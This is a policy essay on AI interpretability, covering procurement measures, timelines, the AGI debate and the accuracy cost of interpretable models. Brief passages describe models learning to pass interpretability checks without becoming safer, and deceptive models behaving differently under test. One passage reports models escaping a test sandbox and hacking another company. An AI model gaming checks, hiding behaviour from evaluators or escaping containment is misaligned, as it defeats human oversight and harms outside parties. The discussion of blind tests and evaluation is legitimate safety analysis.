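The Federation concedes that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult, and that it may be too early even to start on standard measures. An agency could measure how much of a model the vendor has explained. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If he is right, they had found 3% at most. An agency could also reward vendors for the effort they put into interpretability, but a company can work hard on this and still understand little of its model. The worst outcome would be to accept the model's own fluent account of its reasons, which is the easiest thing for a vendor to supply.

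A blind test looks more promising. Anthropic once had a team plant a fault in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. An agency could plant faults in each bidder's model and count how many an outside team finds using the bidder's tools. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and bidders would have to give outsiders access to their models, but the count would at least measure something the agency cares about.

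Even a good measure could become unreliable once contracts depended on it. Amodei warns developers to be very hesitant about training models on the output of interpretability tools, because the tools would then stop being an independent check. A model could learn to pass the check without becoming any safer. A purchasing preference would give vendors a financial incentive to train models this way, unless agencies kept some of their tests secret.

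Agencies also show little sign of making good use of the evidence they already have. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found no public record of how agencies use the government's own model evaluations when they buy AI. It cites government auditors who found that four agencies, including the one that runs central purchasing, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

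For now, Amodei opposes requiring companies to scan their models, because it is unclear what a law should require. A purchasing preference is milder than a mandate, but the purchasing officer would still have to know what to ask for. Until there is a measure, agencies could ask for things they can check, such as access for outside examiners and an account of how the vendor used interpretability tools before release.

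### The timing argument

The Federation wants governments to hurry because human-level general-purpose systems may arrive before anyone can reliably explain how they work. It reports that AI companies expect to need 5 to 10 years to understand reliably how models work internally, while some experts expect human-level systems as early as 2027. If both are right, governments will have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and holding back while rivals go ahead.

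The first date comes from Amodei's essay, and it is less solid than the Federation makes it sound. In April 2025 he wrote that, if progress continued as it was going, he would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. This is one executive's bet, and diagnosing problems falls well short of full understanding. He also set Anthropic a goal of having tools that "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In June 2026 DARPA still listed predicting failures from a model's internals as a challenge for AI Forge, which fits a date in the 2030s and makes 2027 look ambitious.

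Forecasts for the second date now vary widely. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus, in its list of AGI questions, showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. It uses a strict standard, under which AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The White House strategy, from August 2026, lists AGI among the technologies whose timing remains uncertain. So 2027 is still possible, but at the early end of the range.

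The table shows how early or late reliable interpretability would arrive under different combinations. The last column covers the case where Amodei is too optimistic by ten years or more.

| Human-level systems arrive | Interpretability reliable in 2030 | In 2035 | In 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 years late | 8 years late | 18 years late |
| 2032 | 2 years early | 3 years late | 13 years late |
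| 2050 | 20 years early | 15 years early | 5 years early |

If human-level systems arrive in 2027, a new research programme is probably too late to matter much, because no plausible grant would fit several years of basic science into one. A government that expects this should spend more on testing and on ways to limit what AI systems can do, or try to gain time. Amodei proposes using export controls to give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. That would not close a gap of three years, let alone eight.

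Public money could make the most difference if interpretability is due to mature around the time human-level AI arrives. For example, if human-level systems arrive in late 2032 and interpretability is on course for 2035, researchers starting at the end of 2026 would have to work about 40% faster to finish in time. Extra funding might achieve that if a lack of money, computers and access is holding them back. If human-level AI is decades away, the timing argument mostly disappears. Governments could then fund interpretability patiently, like other basic science, and the case for it would depend on how much it improves the models agencies already use.

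If interpretability takes until 2045 or never becomes reliable, speeding up the research will not make the plan work. The Federation acknowledges that some people doubt interpretability and that a safety strategy also needs evaluations and control measures. Amodei adds that partial progress is useful, because each advance makes some faults easier to diagnose. On that view, even research that finishes late has some value, though a tool that finds some faults could also make an agency too confident that no others remain.

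An early breakthrough in capability could also bring reliable interpretability sooner, provided that people can check the work of the AI systems that help with the research. Researchers at Anthropic already use an AI system to work out what a model's features mean, and the Federation expects companies to use their most advanced systems for interpretability research.

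## The case for putting adoption, testing or public purpose first

Some critics would put other goals ahead of both interpretability and the race to AGI. Some care most about how widely a country uses AI, others about who profits from public money, and others about whether hospitals and power grids could cope when AI fails or helps an attacker. These critics would therefore often disagree about a particular grant.

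### Spreading AI through the economy

In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the fact that the White House's AI Action Plan did not use the term "AGI". CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) calls the term arbitrary and argues that the United States lacks careful strategies for adopting AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made a fuller argument in Foreign Affairs that September, in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, which Vandenbroeck reprints. They point out that a German engineer, Nicholas Otto, built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but Ford came to dominate the car market because of its production methods, not its engines.

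Electricity is the usual example of how long adoption takes. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes how electricity had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around the production line. They also had to organise and train their workers differently, and each industry had to work out how by experiment.

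A rough formula captures the argument. Let a country's benefit from AI be

$$B = q \times u$$

where $q$ is the quality of its AI and $u$ is the share of work that uses it well. A country with a quality of 100 and a share of 10% gets 10. A rival with a quality of 80 and a share of 30% gets 24. To catch up, the first country must either make its AI 2.4 times as good or raise its share to 24%, and the second may well be cheaper. In August 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor note, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. That figure is now two years old, but it shows how far apart having a tool and relying on it can be.

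The formula fails if a capability can matter without wide use. An automated researcher like AIR-10 could change the balance between countries even if only one laboratory used it. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* makes the choice depend on how AI develops. If progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow advantage could be decisive, and huge spending on frontier models makes sense. If AI stays excellent at some things and poor at others, adoption is the better investment. The case for adoption therefore depends on a forecast, and its supporters tend to be too confident in it.

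Chessen and Martell combine the two views. They consider American leadership in AGI vital but think a secret, centralised project would lose the public's trust. They add that a contest to build power stations and data centres would suit China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

Their most concrete proposal is an AI version of the agricultural extension office, which brings university research to farmers. An adviser at a state university might help a small machine shop install software that predicts when a lathe will break down, then report any problems with using it. A research agency could pay for several such offices, have them try different methods and publish the comparison. Other shops could then adopt AI with less of the trial and error that electrification required.

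Horowitz and Kahn want AI training for public employees, billions of dollars for government purchasing, and more support for the National AI Research Resource. Only the last is ordinary research spending. Their argument is mostly about a government's whole AI budget, so a research agency could agree with nearly all of it without changing many of its grants.

They also cite industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilot projects never reach production, often because the tool does not fit existing systems or the problem it was bought to solve. If those surveys are right, opacity may be a smaller obstacle to adoption than supporters of interpretability believe.

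### Who gains from the goal

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objects to AGI for a different reason. The institute argues in its 2025 report that today's approach improves AI by adding data and computing power, and that a handful of companies control both. Public support for pursuing AGI strengthens those companies whether or not AGI ever arrives. The institute also cites press reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a government that funded AGI would be funding a company's earnings.

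The institute also thinks AGI has become a reason to neglect other solutions. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people are bad at coordinating on climate change and AGI has a better chance of solving it. Nobody can check such a claim, because it does not specify what AGI would do.

But a goal can enrich companies and still be worth pursuing, as when governments buy vaccines from drug companies. The spending should be judged by what the public gets in return, and a funder can require open weights, published results or a share of the profits. The objection is strong against the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's plan, which would pay leading AI companies to race without requiring any of these, but much weaker against a public project such as OpenEuroLLM, which releases its models.

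Someone worried about concentrated power might object to some adoption programmes as much as to the race to AGI. Horowitz and Kahn want agencies to accept offers from OpenAI and Anthropic that let public employees use their models almost for free, at least for now. A government that trained its whole staff to use those models would find it hard to switch if the price rose.

In *Our governments have sold AI out to Big Tech*, a commentary for Fortune, Ebert (2025) compares frontier models to jumbo jets and complains that governments have forgotten the cars, trains and tankers. She wants them to fund talent, safe ways to share data and the release of data the state already holds. A transport ministry could release records of lorry journeys without the drivers' identities, so that a firm with 20 lorries could train a model to predict delays. A research agency would develop ways to release such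 records without exposing anyone. Ebert works for MOSTLY AI, a company that makes synthetic data (artificial records with the statistical patterns of real ones), so her employer could profit from these policies.

AI Now is more concerned with who makes the decisions. It argues that talk of AGI turns technologists into authorities on fields they don't know. One of its examples is a Nature paper that claimed an automated laboratory had discovered over 40 new materials. Two materials chemists soon criticised the paper for missing systematic errors. An agency that accepted AI Now's argument might put people who work in the relevant field in charge of a project. It could fund nurses and a university to study whether a ward should have an automated alarm for patients who are getting worse, and accept "no" as a useful result.

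### Whether AGI is too vague to guide policy

The critics who favour adoption and the critics of large firms both say AGI is too poorly defined to be a policy goal. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds definitions that range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. Horowitz and Kahn say no one agrees on what would count as reaching AGI, so any policy built on reaching it is dubious.

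But a great deal of spending goes toward vague goals. The United States has paid for a "war on cancer" since 1971 without defining victory, and the money has bought decades of useful biology. AGI has influenced policy too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links the Biden administration's efforts to slow China with chip restrictions to a belief that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

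A government with a vague goal cannot tell when its programme has failed. DARPA could see that Strategic Computing had fallen short partly because it had promised a specific result, a generic expert system, and never got one. An agency interested in AGI could also make failure detectable by funding narrower problems that have their own tests, such as learning a new task without forgetting an old one. An article in Lawfare argues that public funding should concentrate on the unsolved problems that confident predictions leave out. An agency that did this would hardly need the word "AGI", but it would need to take the same care with "interpretability", "adoption" and "resilience", which also have no agreed measures.

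Whether AGI is remote is a separate question, and the critics' evidence on it is now dated. In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the best language models still had many of the faults of 2022's models, including shallow reasoning and poor generalisation. AI Now cites a survey from the same year in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 counts against the claim about generalisation, as it did against Carchidi. It is weaker evidence about the other faults that Horowitz and Kahn listed, such as the lack of long-term memory, and most definitions of AGI require more than a high score on one test.

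Serious forecasts for AGI run from 2028 to 2050, so a government can't safely treat it as a fantasy. CNAS welcomed the Action Plan's silence on AGI, but AEI's *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* criticises the plan for not addressing the risk that machines might outthink their makers and act against their wishes. A later commentary, CNAS (2025), recommends humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible. A government could reasonably plan for AGI without making it a goal of research grants.

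### Testing, standards and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They also think the main protection against misuse has to come from outside the model. If someone asks a language model for a persuasive email to a company's employees, the email could be marketing or the start of a fraud, and the model usually lacks the information to distinguish them. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work without that information. A complete account of the model's internal workings would not help much here, because the harmful intention is in the person using it.

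To guard against accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend auditing systems before and during use, monitoring them, and borrowing safeguards from older kinds of engineering. The third bank could let its language model read loan files but not move money, switch the model off automatically if refusals suddenly doubled, and make every refusal reversible. It could do all this without understanding how the model works internally. Narayanan and Kapoor still count the ability to examine a system's internals as an advantage for defenders, and say that its value depends partly on how much is invested in interpretability techniques.

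They therefore want more research on how criminals actually use AI. They think remarkably little is known about this, because the main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026), they added AI-assisted *red-teaming*, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, for schools, hospitals and power grids. They also want better screening of synthetic biology orders and rewards for finding security flaws. A research agency could pay a university team to attack a copy of a small hospital's network with the newest models, then give the fixes to every hospital with the same equipment.

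Work on resilience is useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about AI in general. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual start does not make AI comparable to past technologies, yet allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. The work is also urgent by their account, because they say openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the best models gains little time. The weak point is delivery, because resilience needs new laws, steady budgets and cooperation between many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is not good at these and has done little so far.

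### Drugs and aircraft

Medicine seems to show that good tests can replace understanding. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although nobody is sure how it steadies mood. Regulators approve drugs because trials show they are effective and safe enough, whether or not anyone can explain how they work.

A drug, however, is the same substance in the trial and in the pharmacy, and human bodies change slowly. A developer may change a model every few weeks, and its users will find uses that nobody tested. (Antibiotics are a closer match, since bacteria evolve resistance, much as attackers adapt to a defence.) A deceptive model might also behave differently because it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that evaluations already test for. But an evaluation can reveal what a model can do and still harm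 outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into another company. CNAS calls the incident the first of its kind to become public.

A medical AI tool is a better comparison than a drug. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure partly to the tool's training data, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what doctors had already concluded. A careful trial on real wards or a careful look at the tool's inputs would have caught this before it went on sale, and checking the inputs would probably have cost less.

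Aviation is a poor example of assurance by testing alone, because the safety it demands is too high for tests to prove. For large airliners, regulators expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. This falls to 5% when

$$t \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

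To be 95% confident of meeting the standard, a manufacturer would have to fly for three billion hours without such a failure, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. Manufacturers therefore also analyse how each part could fail, fit backups and trace the software to written requirements. They don't need a complete theory (engineers still use wind tunnels because turbulence is so hard to calculate), but they need to know a great deal about what is inside the aircraft.

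The same formula shows when testing can be enough. The third bank needs about 3,000 correct decisions in a row to be 95% confident that its language model gets fewer than one loan file in 1,000 wrong. It could check that many in a few weeks. This works only if the files resemble future applications and the bank does not change the model afterwards. A model that controls a power grid might need a failure rate so low that no one could test for it in a lifetime. Even at the bank, the test results would not give a rejected applicant the reason for her refusal.

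## Whether interpretable systems perform worse

On many tabular datasets, interpretable models predict about as well as opaque ones. But the main recent attempts to build interpretable language models have all sacrificed some performance, and how much depends largely on how much of the model people want to be able to understand.

### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation for the good results on tables is a large *Rashomon set*. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a 1950 film in which four characters give entirely different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models $F$ as

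$$\{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \theta\}$$

where $L(f)$ is a model's loss on the training data (its error rate, say), $f^*$ is the best model in the class, and $\theta$ is a small margin that the researcher chooses. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that falls inside this set.

Suppose a bank considers 100,000 possible models. The best one gets 28% of past loans wrong, the bank will accept anything up to 29%, and 1,000 of the models (1%) meet that standard. Suppose also that 526 of the 100,000 are short enough for a person to read. If the short models are scattered at random among the rest, the chance that at least one of them is good enough is

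$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{526} \approx 99.5\%.$$

If only 100 of the models are good enough, the chance falls to about 41%. (The figure of 526 comes from Semenova and colleagues, whose own guarantee also allows for an unlucky sample of data and holds at least 99% of the time.)

But real short models are not a random sample. They could all lie far from the good ones, in which case even a large Rashomon set would contain no readable model. Semenova and colleagues prove that a large set does contain simple models if two conditions hold: simple models can closely approximate those in the larger class, and a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly. They admit that most such conditions are hard to verify on real data, so they offer an indirect sign. If several standard methods score about the same on a dataset, its Rashomon set may well be large, and the expensive search for an interpretable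 model is more likely to succeed.

They also tested increasingly complex models, such as deeper decision trees. On all 52 datasets, training error first fell and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports the same shrinking share on 19 datasets. So the very simplest models do have higher error, but beyond some point extra complexity barely reduces it.

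One likely reason is that whether a borrower misses a payment depends partly on illness, divorce and luck, which are not in the file, so making a model more complicated soon stops improving its predictions. However, these curves only compare trees of different depths and equations of different lengths. A different kind of model, such as a neural network, might do better than any of them.

### A rule list against COMPAS

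The best-known comparison between an interpretable model and an opaque one is Rudin's, between a three-rule list and COMPAS. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) describes how the list was made and tested. The researchers used data on 6,907 people in Broward County who received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014 to predict who would face a new charge within two years. They learned rules from nine tenths of the records and tested them on the remaining tenth, doing this ten times with a different tenth held out each time.

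The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. That is a difference of three or four people in a test group of 692, so the two were about equally accurate. The search produced nearly the same list each time, which suggests that the rules do not depend on one particular sample. When the researchers included race as an input, none of the best lists used it.

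The tie between the rule lists and COMPAS is limited evidence that interpretable models perform as well as opaque ones. About 54% of the people faced no new charge, so a model that predicted "no" for everyone would be right 54% of the time. A defender of opaque models could argue that COMPAS is a weak model, so matching it proves little. But the rule lists were also competitive with a range of other machine-learning models trained on the same records. The tie is therefore more likely to reflect a limit on how accurately new charges can be predicted than a weakness in COMPAS, at least when models use only a few facts about each person.

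The rule list also had an advantage in the comparison, because it was trained on data from other people in the same county whose outcomes were already known, while COMPAS scored everyone before their outcomes were known. A court elsewhere that adopted the Broward rules unchanged would lose that advantage. COMPAS, however, used far more information about each person, with no visible benefit.

Accuracy gave Broward County no reason to buy the secret model over the other one. Both models are wrong about a third of people, and a critic could reasonably conclude that a judge should use neither, but that is an objection to predicting rearrest at all. The case is much weaker evidence about problems on which good models are right 95% of the time, because an opaque model has more detail to exploit there.

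### Comparisons over many tables

Broader comparisons mostly point the same way. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on a public collection of datasets. If predictive power means improvement over guessing, a simple model with 90% of a complex model's power would be right 72% of the time on a task where guessing is right 54% of the time and the complex model 74%.

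In one result, the gap on FICO's loan data was also about two percentage points. At that rate, a bank that decided 100,000 applications would make about 2,000 more mistakes. Technical evidence alone can't settle whether decisions that applicants can check are worth those extra mistakes.

Some interpretable models are more flexible than a scorecard. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) still adds up a separate contribution from each fact, but it replaces the fixed points with curves:

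$$\text{score} = f_1(\text{card use}) + f_2(\text{age of oldest account}) + \dots$$

The curve for card use might stay flat up to 30% of the limit, rise slowly to 75% and then climb steeply. An applicant could find her position on each curve and see what would change if she paid down her cards. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that adding terms for pairs of facts makes these models substantially more accurate, but that GAMs are highly interpretable only if they are simple enough. The FICO data has 23 facts, and so 253 possible pairs, and a model that used them all would not be interpretable in practice. GAMs are also harder to read when there are many possible answers and not just "repay" or "default".

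Patrick Zschech and four colleagues compared five kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with six traditional machine-learning models on a variety of prediction tasks. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they report "no strict trade-off" between interpretability and performance. The same researchers returned to the question with Sven Kruschel in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), which describes the advantage of black-box models as "assumed" and points to a new generation of GAMs as a reason to doubt it.

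"No strict trade-off" means that more interpretability does not always bring less accuracy. An opaque model could still be more accurate on some datasets by a margin that matters. A comparison with traditional models also leaves out *tabular foundation models*, which are neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and then apply what they learned to a new one. If these clearly beat the older opaque models on some kind of data, interpretable models will have a higher score to match there.

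Whichever side is right, it is therefore sensible to follow the advice in *General Pitfalls* to start with a simple model, move on to a GAM and then to something more complex, and measure the gain at each step. A hospital that did this would know how much performance, if any, it would lose by using an interpretable model on its own data, which it could not learn from an average over other people's datasets.

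### Concepts inside a network

Large neural networks also have large Rashomon sets, since many different networks reach the same accuracy on the same data. But this helps little if no short list of rules is nearly as accurate as those networks. Images are made of pixels and documents of words, so they lack the meaningful columns a scorecard relies on. Researchers have therefore tried to build parts that people can read into the network itself.

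A *concept bottleneck model* works in two steps. In a model for chest X-rays, for example, a network first scores concepts that doctors have labelled in the training images, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. A simple formula then adds up the scores to reach a diagnosis. A doctor can see which concepts led to the diagnosis and correct any that are plainly wrong, but she still can't see how the network arrived at each score.

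The drawback is that anything missing from the list of concepts cannot affect the diagnosis. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) mentions later designs that relaxed the bottleneck to recover accuracy, so the strict version must have lost some. Rudin's bird-identifying network lost little, so the loss of accuracy on images evidently depends on the design.

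Madsen and colleagues work at a company, Guide Labs, that has built a language model on this principle. Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters (weights), and its last stage before choosing a word is a layer of concepts. The team had to make the labels first. An automatic system reduced hundreds of millions of tags to more than 33,000 concepts and then marked where they occurred in over a trillion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The score that the model gives each possible next token is an exact sum:

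$$\text{score} = \text{known concepts} + \text{unknown concepts} + \text{residual}$$

The known concepts have human labels. The model finds the unknown ones by itself, and they have no labels. The residual is whatever neither group captures.

After Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, the two groups of concepts together supplied about 89% of the total, measured by size, and the residual supplied the rest. The 89% overstates how interpretable the model is, because it includes concepts that nobody has named. Each token can draw on up to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, far more than the seven or so items that Rudin thinks people can handle at once. The network that detects the concepts is also as opaque as any other. By the standard of the five-line scorecard, Steerling is not interpretable by design, though people can see much more of how it works than they can with an ordinary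 language model.

### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer makes up only about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect that share to fall below 1% in the largest models. They also trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and concluded that it imposes a small performance penalty that stays constant with scale. These are the company's own results. The trend from the smaller models predicted a loss of 2.61 for the full-size model, but the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

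The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from the model's development. The team tried removing the residual, the uninterpreted part of the model, so that every prediction would have to go through the concepts. The model lost so much ability that they kept the residual.

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling with open models of similar size. The scores below are average percentages across seven tests before instruction training and six after it.

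| Model | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling's score is about 11% below the average of the other models, a result the company calls competitive. After instruction training, it is 26% below. The other models' scores come from other publications, and some may not be comparable. For instance, OLMo 2 scored 79.8% on one science test, while no other model in the first column scored above 54%, probably because the test was run differently.

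It is hard to say how much of the gap is due to interpretability. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. Madsen and colleagues also blame two mistakes of their own: a training schedule that hid too much of the text from the model, and too little mathematics and code in the data. An extra round of training recovered some of the lost performance. Neither mistake had much to do with concepts, so the gap in the table is probably larger than the concept layer alone would cause. The experiment with the residual is better evidence that the concept layer reduces performance somewhat.

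### Sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers have tried to make far more of a model readable than its last step. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

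The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, a set of connected units that can do the task without the rest of the network. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. In one sparse model, a unit near the start detects a quotation mark, and another registers its type. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The entire circuit has nine connections, and it could do the task almost perfectly with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. Disabling the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks. The probe in the third bank could not provide this kind of understanding.

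*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, which was not true of ordinary models. The readability therefore seems to be real, but interpretation still takes work. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of researcher time on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and the circuits for harder tasks were less tidy.

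A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. If the ordinary model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Gao and colleagues think better methods could narrow this gap, but they consider such models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

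They propose a more modest use for sparse models, as instruments for studying ordinary ones. In an early test, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one through translators between the two models' internal signals. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model. As intended, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the wrong mark. If this works on larger models, the drawbacks of sparsity would matter less, because nobody would have to deploy the sparse model.

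Steerling's extra 4% and the sparse models' extra factor of 1,000 therefore measure the overhead of different kinds of interpretability. Guide Labs' model shows which concepts feed into a word, while OpenAI's sparse models show how the network computes the answer. Anyone who claims that the overhead of interpretability is small, or that it is ruinous, needs to state how much of the model a person can read.

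### Open-ended work

No system interpretable by design performs nearly as well as the general-purpose models of 2026 on open-ended tasks. A scorecard cannot be used for such tasks, and the sparse models choose between two endings for a line of code. Steerling, the most capable system here and only partly interpretable, scores well below LLaMA3 8B, a small model from 2024. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four possible answers each, Steerling gets 29.5% right, where guessing would get 25%. The other small models compared do little better, at 36.4% or less, but frontier models passed that level long ago.

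This does not prove that an interpretable general-purpose model is impossible, because nobody has spent as much on one as a frontier model costs. Steerling's main training run used 320 processors for about 21 days. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that is around $320,000, less than half the smallest award in DARPA's range for AI Forge, though labelling the data and paying the staff would add a good deal. If Madsen and colleagues are right that the penalty stays fixed, a much larger model of the same design should trail an ordinary one only slightly. Training two large models that differed only in the concept layer would test this directly. The evidence from sparse models is less encouraging for anyone who wants to read the whole computation. Gao and colleagues allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

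An agency can usually find an interpretable system that predicts defaults or rearrests about as well as an uninterpretable one, but for now it cannot find one of similar quality for drafting letters or writing software.

### Checking the output instead

Sometimes people can avoid the trade-off by checking what an opaque model produces. Suppose the third bank's language model writes a program to apply the first bank's five-line scorecard. Each of the five facts about an applicant is either true or false, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible combinations. A checker can run the program on all 32 and compare the results with the table of points. If every result matches, the program is correct, and nobody needs to know how the model wrote it.

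Larger problems have too many cases to try one by one, so the model has to supply a formal proof with its program or theorem. A verifier like the one Dalrymple and colleagues propose can then check the proof.

The bank can use the most capable model available, so the accepted answers lose nothing in quality, but it has to run the model again whenever an attempt fails the check. If each attempt passes independently with probability $p$, the model needs $1/p$ attempts per answer on average, or five if $p$ is 20%. For some problems no answer will ever pass, and the bank will have to do without one or trust an unchecked one.

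People can't always understand an answer that has been checked. A proof might run to a million valid steps and leave a mathematician with no idea why the theorem is true. But a rejected applicant can read the scorecard program and add up her own points. In this way, an opaque model can produce an interpretable one. It could also propose new rule lists for predicting defaults. The bank would test these on past loans like any others, and the winning list would be as easy to follow as one written by a person. Anyone who wants interpretable systems in courts and banks therefore has some reason to welcome more capable opaque ones.

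All of this requires a precise statement of what counts as correct. Writing one for a kind refusal letter is as hard as writing Dalrymple and colleagues' safety specification for a chatbot. The checker also doesn't test whether the statement itself is right. If the bank chose its points badly, the verified program will apply them exactly as specified to all 32 kinds of applicant.

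## Whether understanding a system makes it more reliable and secure

An explanation can prevent a failure only if it is *faithful*, meaning it describes what the system really does. A person or an automatic monitor must then notice the fault it reveals, which may not happen even with a simple model. For example, a person can read an entire scorecard and still not notice that its points are badly chosen. Once the fault is noticed, the correction must also work.

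Some faults slip through at every step. Suppose that explanations reveal a share $r$ of a system's faults, that readers notice a share $n$ of those, and that a share $c$ of the corrections work. The share of faults removed is

$$r \times n \times c.$$

Suppose explanations reveal 80% of a system's faults, readers notice 50% of the faults revealed, and 90% of those noticed are corrected. Explanations would then remove 36% of the faults. Perfect explanations would raise this only to 45%, while readers who noticed 80% of what they were shown would raise it to 58%. With numbers like these, a funder who paid only for better explanations would remove fewer faults than one who paid to help readers notice them.

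### Whether the explanation is true

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. *n-Shapley values*, a common kind of post-hoc explanation, divide the credit for a prediction among single facts and combinations of up to $n$ facts. According to *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), however, these values describe a model faithfully if $n$ is at least as large as the biggest group of facts that interact in the model.

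The FICO loan data has 23 features. If a model combines at most two at a time, a faithful explanation needs up to 276 terms: 23 for single features and 253 for pairs. If the model can combine any number of them, the explanation may need $2^{23}$ terms, or about 8.4 million. Most of these may be close to zero, so the second bank's list of three features could still be roughly right, but the applicant can't tell whether it is.

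An explanation can also look right but have little to do with the model. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2020 test of maps that highlight the important parts of a picture. Researchers replaced layers of a trained network with random values, which destroyed what those layers had learned, and the maps barely changed. In a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, the sentences that most strongly activated one unit shared a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on another dataset.

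Simple checks exposed both mistakes, so researchers can at least test faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that faithfulness is well defined, and that explanations of a network should be causal and open to disproof. The third bank's researchers would meet that standard if they predicted the effect of removing the missed-payment signal before they removed it.

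Systems that are interpretable by design avoid the problem, since the scorecard is its own explanation. They still need someone to read them well.

### What DARPA learned from 12,700 people

DARPA's Explainable AI programme paid eleven teams to build systems that could explain themselves and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Turek, the programme's manager, reports in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)* that its user studies had 12,700 participants. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest worked alone, many online.

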